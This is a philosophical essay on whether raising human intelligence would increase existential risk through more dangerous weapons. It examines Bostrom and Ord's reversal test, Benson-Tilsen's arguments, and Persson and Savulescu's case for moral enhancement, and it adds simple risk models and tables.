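If anything tuned human intelligence to the right level, evolution is the obvious candidate. The heart is probably about the right size for the body, because people with hearts that were much too large or too small tended to die young. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but not for intelligence. Modern life rewards reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material, which were of little use on the savanna. Large brains also had greater drawbacks in the past. They use a lot of energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and large heads made birth more dangerous before caesarean sections. Evolution may also have missed a better design because reaching it required several mutations at once. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, which is different from living well. Nor could it have set human intelligence at a safe level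 for handling atomic bombs, which did not exist until 1945.

Another defence is that change is itself a burden. Most people agree that the metric system is better than American measures, but the burden of switching might outweigh the benefits for the United States. Bostrom and Ord expect smarter children to need new school curricula and harder games, and perhaps to cause some friction with less intelligent parents. They reply that a society bears these burdens once and keeps the benefits permanently.

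That seems right for curricula but less convincing for weapons. Many of society's safeguards depend on some things being difficult. Very few people can make a dangerous virus more contagious, and governments have planned their precautions around that fact. If many more people suddenly could, the old precautions would fail at once, and better ones would take years to set up. A catastrophe in the meantime might happen only once, but permanent benefits could not make up for it if nobody survived.

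A third defence is caution about the unknown. Someone may doubt that the present level of intelligence is best and still think it unwise to experiment, if the possible gains are small and the possible losses enormous. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that the gains may be larger than anyone can picture. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of the other things its descendants would value.

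The tribe could not have foreseen the atomic bomb either. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also doubts that it would have become happier. More intelligent members would probably have learned to live longer, which he counts in favour of the change. But people with simple lives in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. Bostrom and Ord can reply that happiness is not the only thing worth having, and that pre-industrial societies also have music and stories, which *Australopithecus* probably did not. Either way, the example is a poor guide to risk, because the people telling it are descendants who survived.

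The last of the four defences depends on a person-affecting view of ethics, on which people should do what is best for those who already exist or will exist anyway. Choosing a different embryo doesn't benefit the child, because without that choice there would have been a different child. Bostrom and Ord point out that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to deliberately select embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. They say that whatever explains that judgement may also favour selecting for higher intelligence. For instance, older people benefit when the younger generation is better at inventing cures. The case is simpler for people who already exist. Nobody thinks an adult should eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so anyone who thinks that becoming slightly more intelligent would also be bad needs to explain why.

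A very large increase in intelligence might turn someone into a different person. Bostrom and Ord compare this to growing up, which changes a child enormously and is still good for the child. But children grow up alongside other children, among adults who have been through it. McDonald argues in *The Prudential Rationality of Radical Cognitive Enhancement* (2022) that small enhancements are good for the people who have them, but that very large ones would probably damage their relationships with everyone else.

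### What they say about worse weapons

Bostrom and Ord list the fear that smarter people would be "better at inventing destructive weapons" alongside worries such as boredom and existential dread. They never return to weapons specifically, but they answer every argument from risk by saying that enhancement may create some new dangers but may also reduce old ones. Smarter people could protect themselves better against natural threats such as pandemics, and might notice dangers that nobody has understood yet. If enhancement would reduce overall risk, that could even be a strong reason to pursue it quickly.

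All of this could be true and still leave open whether greater intelligence would create larger dangers than it prevents. People who hold this view are right that a fair comparison has to include both. But those who worry about the bomb have usually thought of the safeguards too, and expect the weapons to come before them.

Clarke notes that opponents rarely distinguish the harm enhancement might do if it goes wrong from the harm it might do if it succeeds. Worse weapons would come from success, so medical testing would not address the fear of them. A treatment could have no side effects in any patient and still produce a generation better at designing pathogens.

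### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord add a story that they think answers all four defences together. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply, and it will cause mild brain damage that makes everyone slightly less intelligent. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. It seems obvious that people should take the therapy and keep their current level of intelligence.

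Many years later the chemical is about to disappear from the water, and everyone's brain will recover. Because the therapy is permanent, people will then become more intelligent than they have ever been. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Leaving the water clean has the same result as using the therapy in a world where nobody had poisoned the water. So if it is good to leave the water clean, it would also be good to use the therapy now.

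Bostrom and Ord call this the double reversal test. It works because there are two ways to keep to the status quo: people can keep intelligence at its present level, or they can avoid interfering with whatever is going to happen. Usually both count against enhancement, but in the story they conflict. Keeping intelligence level is a reason to use the therapy when the poison arrives, and not interfering is a reason to leave the water clean when the poison goes. Bostrom and Ord think that anyone who refuses to put the poison back has already taken evolution, costs, risk and effects on particular people into account.

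The story is clever, and I suspect most people feel its pull, but they may refuse to poison the water for reasons that have little to do with long-term consequences. Most people think it is wrong to damage someone's brain even to prevent a distant harm, just as it would be wrong to injure physicists to slow down research. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that acting and allowing may differ morally, and ask readers to judge the consequences alone, which is hard when the action is poisoning a city. Someone could refuse because it is an assault and have no opinion about whether smarter people would build worse weapons.

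Christian Weidemann, a German philosopher, makes a more practical criticism. He thinks the story can confuse the issue because it hides the drawbacks of the transition. For many real enhancements, people need to decide whether the benefits outweigh those drawbacks. In the story, the therapy is already in everyone's body by the time anyone has to decide about becoming smarter, and society has had years to get used to the idea. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar objection and reply that a little less psychological discomfort could hardly be decisive. They are probably right about discomfort, but the drawbacks that matter more for safety, such as precautions that no longer work, would arise both in the story and in real cases when intelligence rises.

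In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord repeat the disaster several times. Each poison leads to a new therapy, and each time the poison disappears, people end up smarter, until average intelligence is much higher than today's. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. No point may stand out to the people living through it. But steps that each seem harmless can still lead somewhere dangerous, so being unable to name the bad step is not strong evidence that there isn't one.

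### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. He argued that those who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect critics to justify refusing to prepare for a technology that nobody has. He compared this to creationists who want schools to teach creationism because biologists cannot prove evolution with absolute certainty.

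Clarke thinks the comparison of Bostrom and Ord to creationists is wrong. Creationists have to ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution to claim equal treatment, but there is no comparable evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to ignore. Nordmann's case is also weaker than it was in 2007, since parents can now pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ. But he would still be right to call a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points speculative.

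Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already perfect and endorsing enhancement. This is not quite fair, since they say themselves that a person can defend the status quo on grounds of cost or risk without thinking it is optimal. His better point is that they treat human traits as if each could be changed without affecting the others. They say that intelligence may be several abilities and that the test works for each one. But safety may depend on how the abilities fit together, for instance on whether judgement keeps up with inventiveness, and testing each ability separately would not show that.

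Clarke accepts that the reversal test has some use but wants to modify it. He argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. He also doesn't think worries about smarter people being selfish and parochial can be answered by saying that biologists could improve their morals as well, because the way human morality evolved makes this very unlikely to succeed.

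Arguing about the burden of proof at all may be a mistake. *Burden of Proof in Bioethics* criticises such arguments in debates about organ sales, enhancement and precaution, and concludes that decision-makers have to choose the policy with the best reasons behind it. This seems right for a question about catastrophe. The reversal test is a good way to make people state their reasons. But if a critic has no good explanation for why the present level of intelligence is safest, that is very little evidence about what smarter people would build.

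Other objections are about fairness. Some critics say that nobody gains if every child becomes smarter, because a higher score is only worth having when others score lower. Bostrom and Ord quote Kean Birch making this argument and find it puzzling. It applies to competition for university places but not to most uses of intelligence. A country where everyone can read, for example, is better off than one where nobody can. Birch's later response, *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008), describes opponents of enhancement as arguing that new technologies won't solve problems such as inequality and social injustice. That is probably true, but vaccines don't solve those problems either, and they are still worth having.

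*The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2008 thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, accepts that higher intelligence could be good for whoever has it. But it argues that the best-off would probably get most of the enhancement, which would be seriously unjust to people who could not afford it. This argument answers the reversal test because it gives a reason to oppose enhancement other than a preference for things as they are.

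Bostrom and Ord had discussed unequal access in 2006. They suggest asking whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. If not, equality does not outweigh everything else. They also ask whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read in the centuries when only elites could. Their remedy is to provide enhancement cheaply through public health care. They concede in a footnote that the test works badly for people in the middle. Making an average person better or worse off increases inequality, so that person is already at a local optimum for equality. The thesis concerns the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, so the concession does not apply to it. The disagreement there is about how bad the injustice would be. Unequal access also matters to the danger from weapons, because it affects who could stop whom.

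### Why doing good might take more intelligence than doing harm

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on ways of amplifying human intelligence, and he had taken for granted that this was a good idea until several people asked him about it. In November 2025, writing as tsvibt, he set out his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and invited counterarguments. Most of the essay concerns the risk from AI, but several of its arguments would apply to any dangerous technology. His basic intuition is that intelligence gives people more power, and that they use power mostly to get what they value and to help those they love. He allows for exceptions, such as people who sell cigarettes or leaded petrol.

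He then argues that only a few of the many possible actions lead to good outcomes. Almost any change to a living body, for example, makes it worse. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, he says, it is much easier to pile up nuclear material that melts down than to control the pile and get useful energy from it. If helping takes more ideas than harming, a shortage of ideas limits help more than harm, so extra intelligence should mostly go towards good outcomes.

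People already have the knowledge and intelligence to do a lot of harm, such as burning down a hospital. But some harm is still out of reach because it is difficult. The atomic bomb took many of the best physicists of the time and an enormous industrial effort. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled nuclear reaction in 1942, without a meltdown, nearly three years before anyone exploded a bomb. So a deliberate catastrophe can require more ideas than a careful experiment.

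If Benson-Tilsen's premise is true and harm takes fewer ideas than help, then as people become more intelligent, they will learn how to cause a given kind of catastrophe before they learn how to prevent it. Nuclear physics fits this fairly well, since bombs came before any reactor that generated electricity, and long before any reliable defence against missiles. The premise therefore gives people who are still entering the dangerous period a reason to worry, even though it is good news for those who have already been through it.

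His next argument is that some problems allow only one attempt. A country has only one government at a time, so it cannot try out a hundred constitutions to see which works best over a century. If a mistake with a technology kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. People who just want to have a large effect and don't mind if it is bad can usually fail and try again. Without trial and error, people have to think a problem through in advance, so Benson-Tilsen infers that intelligence helps more with protecting the world than with endangering it.

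This reason is more specific than the one about narrow targets, and I find it more persuasive. A government can test a missile, see it fail, and build another, but the people who have to prevent nuclear war cannot run the war a few times to see how it starts. They do learn from false alarms, and many protective measures, such as vaccines, go through ordinary trials. But when trial and error is impossible, defenders need foresight more than weapon builders do. It is uncertain whether higher intelligence supplies that kind of foresight or mainly makes people better at building missiles.

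Benson-Tilsen also thinks that wide access would reduce the danger. Societies usually rely on a large moral majority to restrain the few who would do serious harm. If only a small group can become more intelligent, it may escape that restraint, or start to misbehave because it can. If everyone can, the majority also gets better at restraining people, and perhaps at working out what is right. He says this holds only if access is wide, which it is not while embryo screening costs thousands of dollars on top of IVF.

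If everyone gained 30 IQ points, the share of people above today's 145 would rise nearly 120-fold, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 6. If the same small fraction of them wanted to cause a catastrophe, and each needed only intelligence to do it, there would also be nearly 120 times as many capable attackers. If the authorities now miss one such person in ten, they could miss only about one in 1,200 to keep the danger the same. They would also have nearly 120 times as many brilliant people to help them, which might be enough, especially if attacks need money, equipment and accomplices that leave a trail. But they would have to stop every attack, and outnumbering the attackers doesn't guarantee that.

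Some people object that a clever society would put its cleverness to bad use. Benson-Tilsen replies that they have noticed a terrible problem and ought to be working on it. If society reliably turns good ideas into harm, fixing that is a difficult intellectual task, which more intelligence would make easier. He also doubts that the objectors are sincere, since few of them seem to be investigating why society works so badly. But they could be right even if they are insincere. More intelligence could help solve the problem and still make it worse, if the harm comes sooner than the solution.

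### Where the danger peaks

Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for minimizing that risk, so raising intelligence would probably reduce it. He says this is not really a proof.

For small changes along a smooth curve, the conclusion follows from the other two lines. If humans are not at the lowest point and moving down doesn't help, then moving up must. But the second line, which uses the reversal test, doesn't establish which way to move. Bostrom and Ord say only that from most points a small shift "in the appropriate direction" would improve things. Benson-Tilsen gets the direction entirely from his first line, where his only argument is the word "No".

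Bostrom and Ord could expect that answer because they were asking about everything that makes life better or worse. Less intelligent people would have worse medicine and fewer good books, so lowering intelligence looks plainly bad. But worse medicine hardly affects existential risk unless a disease could kill everyone, and having fewer good books doesn't affect it at all. Asked only whether lowering intelligence would reduce existential risk, someone who envies the mouse its safety may well answer yes. That person would pass the reversal test as Sandel does, by favoring a change in the opposite direction.

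A simple model shows how both sides could be partly right. Let *b* be the chance that somebody can build a weapon that could end civilisation, and *p* the chance that others would prevent its use. Then

risk = b × (1 − p)

Mice have a *b* of zero. As a species becomes more intelligent, *b* and *p* both rise, but not necessarily at the same time. In the invented figures below, *b* rises first.

| Level of intelligence | Can build the weapon (b) | Can prevent its use (p) | Risk |
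|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mouse) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

The risk would be low at the mouse's level, highest around level 3, and low again at the highest levels. A species at level 2 would make itself less safe by becoming slightly more intelligent, because it would be three times as likely to have the weapon and only a little better at preventing its use. A species at level 4 would make itself safer by becoming more intelligent, because it already has nearly all of that danger and still has a lot to learn about prevention. The reversal test correctly finds that neither species is at the safest level, but it doesn't show that the first should become less intelligent and the second more intelligent.

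The size of the change also matters. Going from level 2 to level 3 raises the risk from 18 to 42 percent, but going to level 6 reduces it to 1 percent. A large increase can therefore be wise even where a small one would be a mistake, provided that people survive the levels in between. Bostrom and Ord admit that their test is less decisive for large changes, since a longer stretch of the curve is more likely to contain an optimum. The test is therefore least reliable for the gains of 30 or 50 points that could change the world's prospects.

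People who lost intelligence would still have their weapons, so a species couldn't go back down the hill the way it came up, although the model has so far assumed it could. If the species at level 2 fell to level 1, *b* would still be 20 percent but *p* would drop to zero, and the risk would rise from 18 to 20 percent. Going up to level 3 would raise it to 42 percent. Level 2 would then be a local optimum after all, because moving in either direction would increase the risk. The same would be true of every other level on the way up the hill where losing intelligence means losing some control over existing weapons.

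This undermines Benson-Tilsen's second line. It would no longer be a coincidence for humans to be at a local optimum, because anyone climbing the hill would be at one. He may well be right that less intelligent people would be in more danger now, but the existing warheads are enough to explain that. They would make it true whether the next few points of IQ led to a safer world or to something worse than the bomb. There may also be more than one hill. *b* is already 100 percent for nuclear weapons, so more intelligence can't make anyone more able to invent them, and might help to prevent their use. For a weapon that nobody has thought of yet, humans may still be at the bottom of the hill, as mice are for nuclear weapons.

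## The view that morals must improve before intelligence does

Whether people use a terrible weapon depends on what they want as well as how clever they are. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence is dangerous unless people also become more moral. They doubt that parents and schools can improve morals fast enough, so they want scientists to look for drugs or genetic methods of moral enhancement. Neither opposes enhancement in general, and Savulescu had argued for years that people have a moral obligation to provide genetic enhancements that would make lives much better.

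### The argument step by step

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. They cite a student at Virginia Tech who shot 32 people dead in 2007, most of them within minutes, and write that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris called this "manifestly absurd". He pointed to a passenger who jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner in December 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. He also mentioned vaccines, which save millions of lives and continue to do so every year.

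In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, a 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu argue that it is easier to kill people than to save them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any ordinary day, but hardly anyone is ever in a position to save a planeload of people, because the plane must already be in danger. Colonial settlers needed no medical knowledge to spread smallpox with infected blankets, while protecting people from it took a vaccine and, eventually, a ten-year campaign in every country. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stands only while nearly all of them stay in place.

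They are right about what one person can do on an ordinary day. But a defender only has to stop an attack, not produce a benefit equal to the harm it would cause, and a good lock on a laboratory freezer may be enough. Benson-Tilsen starts from much the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion about intelligence, so the premise does not settle the matter.

A stronger version of the premise concerns what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can guarantee that such life will continue forever. Harris objects that someone could save the world just as quickly by killing the person about to destroy it. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone else might try to destroy it tomorrow, or an asteroid might strike.

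The next premise is about how human morals evolved. In their *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), Persson and Savulescu write that humans have spent almost all of their history in small, close-knit societies with primitive technology. On their account, this has left people short-sighted in much the way Gregg describes, concerned mostly with themselves and a few people close to them, and unable to respond adequately to the suffering of large numbers. Persson and Savulescu add that people are more reluctant to harm than eager to help, but that both feelings are weaker towards outsiders.

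To show how violent people can be without modern institutions, Persson and Savulescu cite a claim that one in three young men in pre-industrial societies died in fights. Anthropologists dispute figures like this. Persson and Savulescu also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed 2 billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as wars in a typical tribal society. They take this as a warning, because weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could wipe out humanity.

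But Pinker's estimate is a problem for their view. If it is roughly right, the death rate from war fell about twentyfold while human biology stayed nearly the same, so laws, police forces, trade and schooling must have caused most of the decline. Persson and Savulescu also say that morals have improved very little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. If people's motives have hardly changed and only their circumstances have, then better circumstances can prevent a great deal of killing on their own.

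Persson and Savulescu think the weapons that a few governments acquired in the middle of the twentieth century could destroy the world. They expect many more people, "perhaps millions", to have that power during this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Their most worrying example is mousepox, a relative of smallpox. Scientists have modified mousepox so that it kills every mouse it infects, and someone might do the same to smallpox.

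They don't explain how they arrive at "perhaps millions", and they tend to exaggerate what the weapons could do. Dirty bombs in twenty large cities, another of their examples, would be horrifying but would leave nearly everyone alive. Still, the trend they describe is plausible, because a technique that only a few laboratories can manage often becomes routine for graduate students a decade or two later.

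Persson and Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and so bring forward the day when many people can kill millions. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do so, a population of billions is bound to include some who do. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral enhancement is urgent.

### What they conclude about cognitive enhancement

Many summaries make the 2008 conclusion sound stronger than it is. As Harris quotes it, Persson and Savulescu say that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement makes this worse until effective moral enhancement exists. Since they thought moral enhancement was probably a long way off, they saw a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. They acknowledged reasons to support it, such as better protection from asteroids and epidemics, and did not try to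 decide which side was stronger. They expected research on cognitive enhancement to continue anyway, and wanted research on moral enhancement to accompany it. They said that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

They did lean to one side, though. *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010) quotes their comparison with a lottery that offers a 2 percent chance of winning a small amount and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. They thought it would be "almost crazy" to enter, and that further scientific advances are similar, because life is already good and would get only slightly better. The lottery has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than half of everything the player owns, so they are right to refuse to enter for a small prize. Fenton objects that the prize is not small, because science could do a lot for people whose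 lives are not already good, such as those with incurable diseases or failing crops.

In 2011 Persson and Savulescu became more pessimistic about technology but more relaxed about enhancement. They speculated that technological development had been for the worse overall since about half a century earlier, when it gave people the means of causing Ultimate Harm. They thought this would remain so until people could handle those means responsibly. They denied wanting to stop cognitive enhancement, because scientists might need it to discover moral enhancement in time, and asked, "Why can't we have both?" On this later view, morals don't have to improve before intelligence does, as long as research on both goes ahead.

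Their book, *Unfit for the Future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), argues that humanity's future depends on radical moral enhancement. Its publisher, Oxford University Press, describes the two main threats as war and climate change. In a later article, Savulescu grants the philosopher William MacAskill's point that people sometimes help others for its own sake and rarely harm them for its own sake, but argues that the ease of doing harm counteracts this. If most people mean well, the danger from weapons comes mainly from a small minority.

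### Why a tiny minority is enough

Suppose that *n* people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *q* of causing one in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − q. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a million people and a *q* of one in ten million, the risk of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent a year and 63 percent over ten years. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how little malice it would take, since a person with that *q* would need ten million years, on average, to cause a catastrophe.

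The risk can also come from a few people. If ten of the million people each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the rest have no chance, the yearly risk is almost exactly the same, at 9.6 percent, even though 99.999 percent of the people with access are harmless.

| People with access (n) | Yearly chance for each (q) | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
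| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |

When *q* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *q*. Making everyone ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe lowers the risk from 9.5 percent to 1 percent, and so does letting only a tenth as many people have the means. Persson and Savulescu give a good reason to reduce the product, but moral enhancement is only one way to do that. Governments already reduce *n* by guarding plutonium and licensing laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and they can require companies that make DNA to check what customers are ordering.

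Those methods work best when a weapon needs rare materials, and less well when the main obstacle is knowing how to make it, because nobody can take back a published method. Cognitive enhancement could also raise *n* by enabling more people to follow difficult methods. If the means ever became as common as cars, restricting access would require constant surveillance of nearly everyone, and changing people's motives might seem gentler.

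The product would have to fall about 55-fold to bring the risk down from 9.5 percent a year to Ord's 1 in 6 over a century. A modest improvement in most people's character would not come close to achieving this, but locking up materials and watching for suspicious purchases might, at least for some weapons.

### Accidents, and the people who would refuse

People also cause disasters without meaning to. Harris quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that "in a global village there will be global village idiots" and that one might be too many. Harris thinks carelessness, new diseases, asteroids and climate change are at least as likely as malice to cause a catastrophe, and that moral enhancement would do nothing about stupidity. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence may be just as dangerous. They claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not sufficient.

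In the example above, if half of *q* came from mistakes, a perfect moral enhancement would lower the yearly risk from 9.5 percent to 4.9 percent. That would be well worth having, but it would leave a 39 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years. Making people more careful or more competent might be the only way to lower that chance further.

The most dangerous people would also probably be the least willing to take part. Suppose half of the million people with access volunteer and the treatment works perfectly. If the ten dangerous people were as willing as everyone else, five of them would be cured, and the risk would fall from 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent. But if only one of the ten volunteered, the risk would fall only to 8.6 percent. Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008 and said that moral enhancement would have to extend to everyone.

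Improving only the well-meaning majority could still help in other ways. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, a 2020 paper, distinguishes things people built to destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from dangers that continue because people are too apathetic to change their behaviour, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. A slightly more altruistic majority could make a large difference to climate change, since no single person causes it. It might also vote to spend more on guarding laboratories, but moral enhancement is a more natural answer to climate change than to the lone attacker, the main concern of the 2008 paper.

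### What waiting would cost

Moral enhancement by drugs or genes does not exist, and discovering it would take a lot of science. Fenton argues that this creates a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu. If scientists push ahead, the same knowledge may help someone destroy humanity. If they hold back, they will never find the moral enhancement that is supposed to prevent that.

Fenton also thinks that slowing down would be dangerous. She suggests, for example, that enhanced scientists and economists might find solutions to climate change before it is too late, whereas unenhanced people will almost certainly find none. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary people, who have already made solar panels and batteries cheap. But she is right that refusing cognitive enhancement doesn't guarantee survival and might make it less likely.

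Persson and Savulescu answered Fenton in 2011 by defending the special weight they give to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe. Doing so is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether to go faster or slower, because both may carry such a risk. Their other answer, that people can have both kinds of enhancement, is better. Governments could fund more work on moral psychology without stopping other research.

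Harris is more concerned that each year of delay means deaths from diseases that smarter scientists might have learned to cure. He adds that it would take a long time to develop moral enhancement, longer to get it to everyone, and longer still to find out whether it worked. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want this delay, but Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), think Harris's complaint is fair, since anyone who calls the risks of cognitive enhancement unacceptable without moral enhancement is in effect asking people to wait.

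Gordon and Ragonese suggest a two-stage solution. In the first stage, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would get access to new forms of cognitive enhancement. The second stage would begin only once moral enhancement was safe and effective. Moral enhancement would then be available to everyone but optional, though people who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first.

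The first stage keeps *n* small. With the figures used above, a thousand enhanced researchers would create a yearly risk of only 0.01 percent, even if every one of them could cause a catastrophe. Some of them might be bad people, but Gordon and Ragonese point out that a small, carefully chosen group is much less likely than the general population to include someone who wants to destroy the world, and they would add psychological screening. They admit that the enhancements might leak to the public, but they accept this risk because they think it is smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

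The plan has practical problems. There is nothing very useful to give the researchers yet. Embryo selection would take about thirty years to produce a scientist, and an embryo cannot agree to moral enhancement as a condition of being selected for intelligence. The second stage would also screen only people who wanted to become smarter, and a vicious person who was already a good microbiologist would have no reason to apply.

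### Whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate

A programme that raises morals but not intelligence, or the reverse, assumes that the two can be separated. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon argue that they cannot, at least as aims. They say cognitive enhancement is whatever aims at cognitive flourishing, meaning a mind that is doing well as a mind. Persson and Savulescu equate this flourishing with gaining knowledge, but it also includes wisdom.

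Carter and Gordon imagine a man named Derek who spends nearly all his time memorising sports statistics. He knows more facts than most people, but his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He seems to lack practical wisdom, which is knowing how to live well. Carter and Gordon argue that wisdom is also a moral good, so anyone who really aims to improve people's minds is partly aiming to improve their morals. If they are right, cognitive enhancement would be less risky than Persson and Savulescu think.

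This may be true of what enhancement aims to do, but the risk comes from its effects, and it may raise IQ without improving wisdom. Derek is an example, because he has gained a great deal of one cognitive good while losing another. A pill that improved only a weapons designer's memory could still be dangerous, even if a full cognitive enhancement would have made him wise as well.

The two abilities overlap in practice. Harris thinks that racism is usually based on false beliefs, and that education, public disapproval and laws have greatly reduced it over the past hundred years. Persson and Savulescu accept that education helps, but say that knowing racism is false does not remove every hostile feeling towards outsiders. They point to the mass killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. More generally, they say that people often know what is right and don't do it, and that more knowledge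 cannot fix that. This is a good reply to the idea that cognitive enhancement alone is enough. Neither side gives evidence on whether more intelligent people behave better.

### Freedom, and who would be in charge

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks goodness has to be a choice and that there is "no virtue in doing what you must". He says he would not want to trade freedom for survival, though he admits he might lose his nerve.

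Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would not reduce freedom, whether or not causes fully determine what people do. If freedom is compatible with determinism, enhanced people would be as free as very good people are now, who find it almost impossible to do something cruel. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no treatment could fully determine it either, and people would still sometimes do wrong. This reply seems right about a person who has better motives, but it does much less to settle whether somebody else may install them.

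Persson and Savulescu also imagine a God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. It would remove the danger without making anyone more moral. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) argues that people would keep extensive freedom under such a machine, and that protecting victims justifies the loss of some freedom.

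In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2013) argues that the real threat to freedom is the power that the enhancers would have over the enhanced. He thinks someone can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them, as long as another person could interfere at will, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Even if a God Machine never stopped an innocent person, everyone would live at the mercy of whoever controlled it and decided what counted as an atrocity.

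Sparrow also worries about equality. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, he assumes that moral enhancement would have to reach the whole of society to work as promised. As Gordon and Ragonese describe his view, such a programme would have to identify some people as morally better than others, which conflicts with treating everyone as equals, and enhanced people might gain too much political power. Gordon and Ragonese reply that their programme would be voluntary, and that any remaining inequality would probably be less serious than the existential risk the programme helped to reduce.

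A voluntary programme avoids most of the power that worries Sparrow, but it would miss many of the people Persson and Savulescu are worried about. A compulsory one would reach them only if some authority could test and treat every person on Earth, and it would probably have to force some of them. A corrupt government with that power could make its citizens obedient and claim that it had made them moral. Persson and Savulescu would then have replaced a danger from a million people with one from a few, who might be much more likely to abuse their power.

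*Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014), a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which Savulescu directed, points out that the programme's designers would have the same moral defects as everyone else. If they write the rules before anyone improves, the rules will reflect those defects, but improving people first would mean doing it without proper rules.

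This worry is serious, but it goes too far if it means that flawed people can never improve themselves. Flawed people wrote constitutions that restrain flawed rulers, and later generations corrected some of the mistakes in them. A moral enhancement that people could stop taking would allow the same kind of correction, but a permanent genetic change might not, especially if it altered people's views on whether it had been a good idea.

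### What the drugs do

Persson and Savulescu think moral enhancement is possible in principle because morals have a biological basis. They cite evidence that identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice, and that women are on average more empathetic than men and commit far fewer murders. They suggest that drugs or genetic methods could make men more like women, or at least more like the men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. This might well reduce assaults and murders. It's less clear that it would stop a patient, unaggressive person who wants to build a biological weapon because they believe the world would be better off without people.

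*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles on whether it is desirable to improve people's morals by biological means. Experiments on drugs that might do this have mostly been small, and the largest had disappointing results.

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding between mothers and infants. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men sniff either oxytocin or a placebo and then play a game in which an investor gives money to a stranger, who may return some or none of it. Thirteen of the 29 investors who took oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with six of the 29 who took the placebo. The result made oxytocin famous as a possible moral drug. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 people and found that oxytocin did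 not increase trust when they followed the original design.

Trust would have been an odd kind of moral improvement anyway, because a trusting person is easier to cheat. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made men more generous towards their own small team but not towards a rival team. Their samples were also small, so this finding may not hold up either. If it does, oxytocin would strengthen the favouritism towards one's own group that Persson and Savulescu want to weaken.

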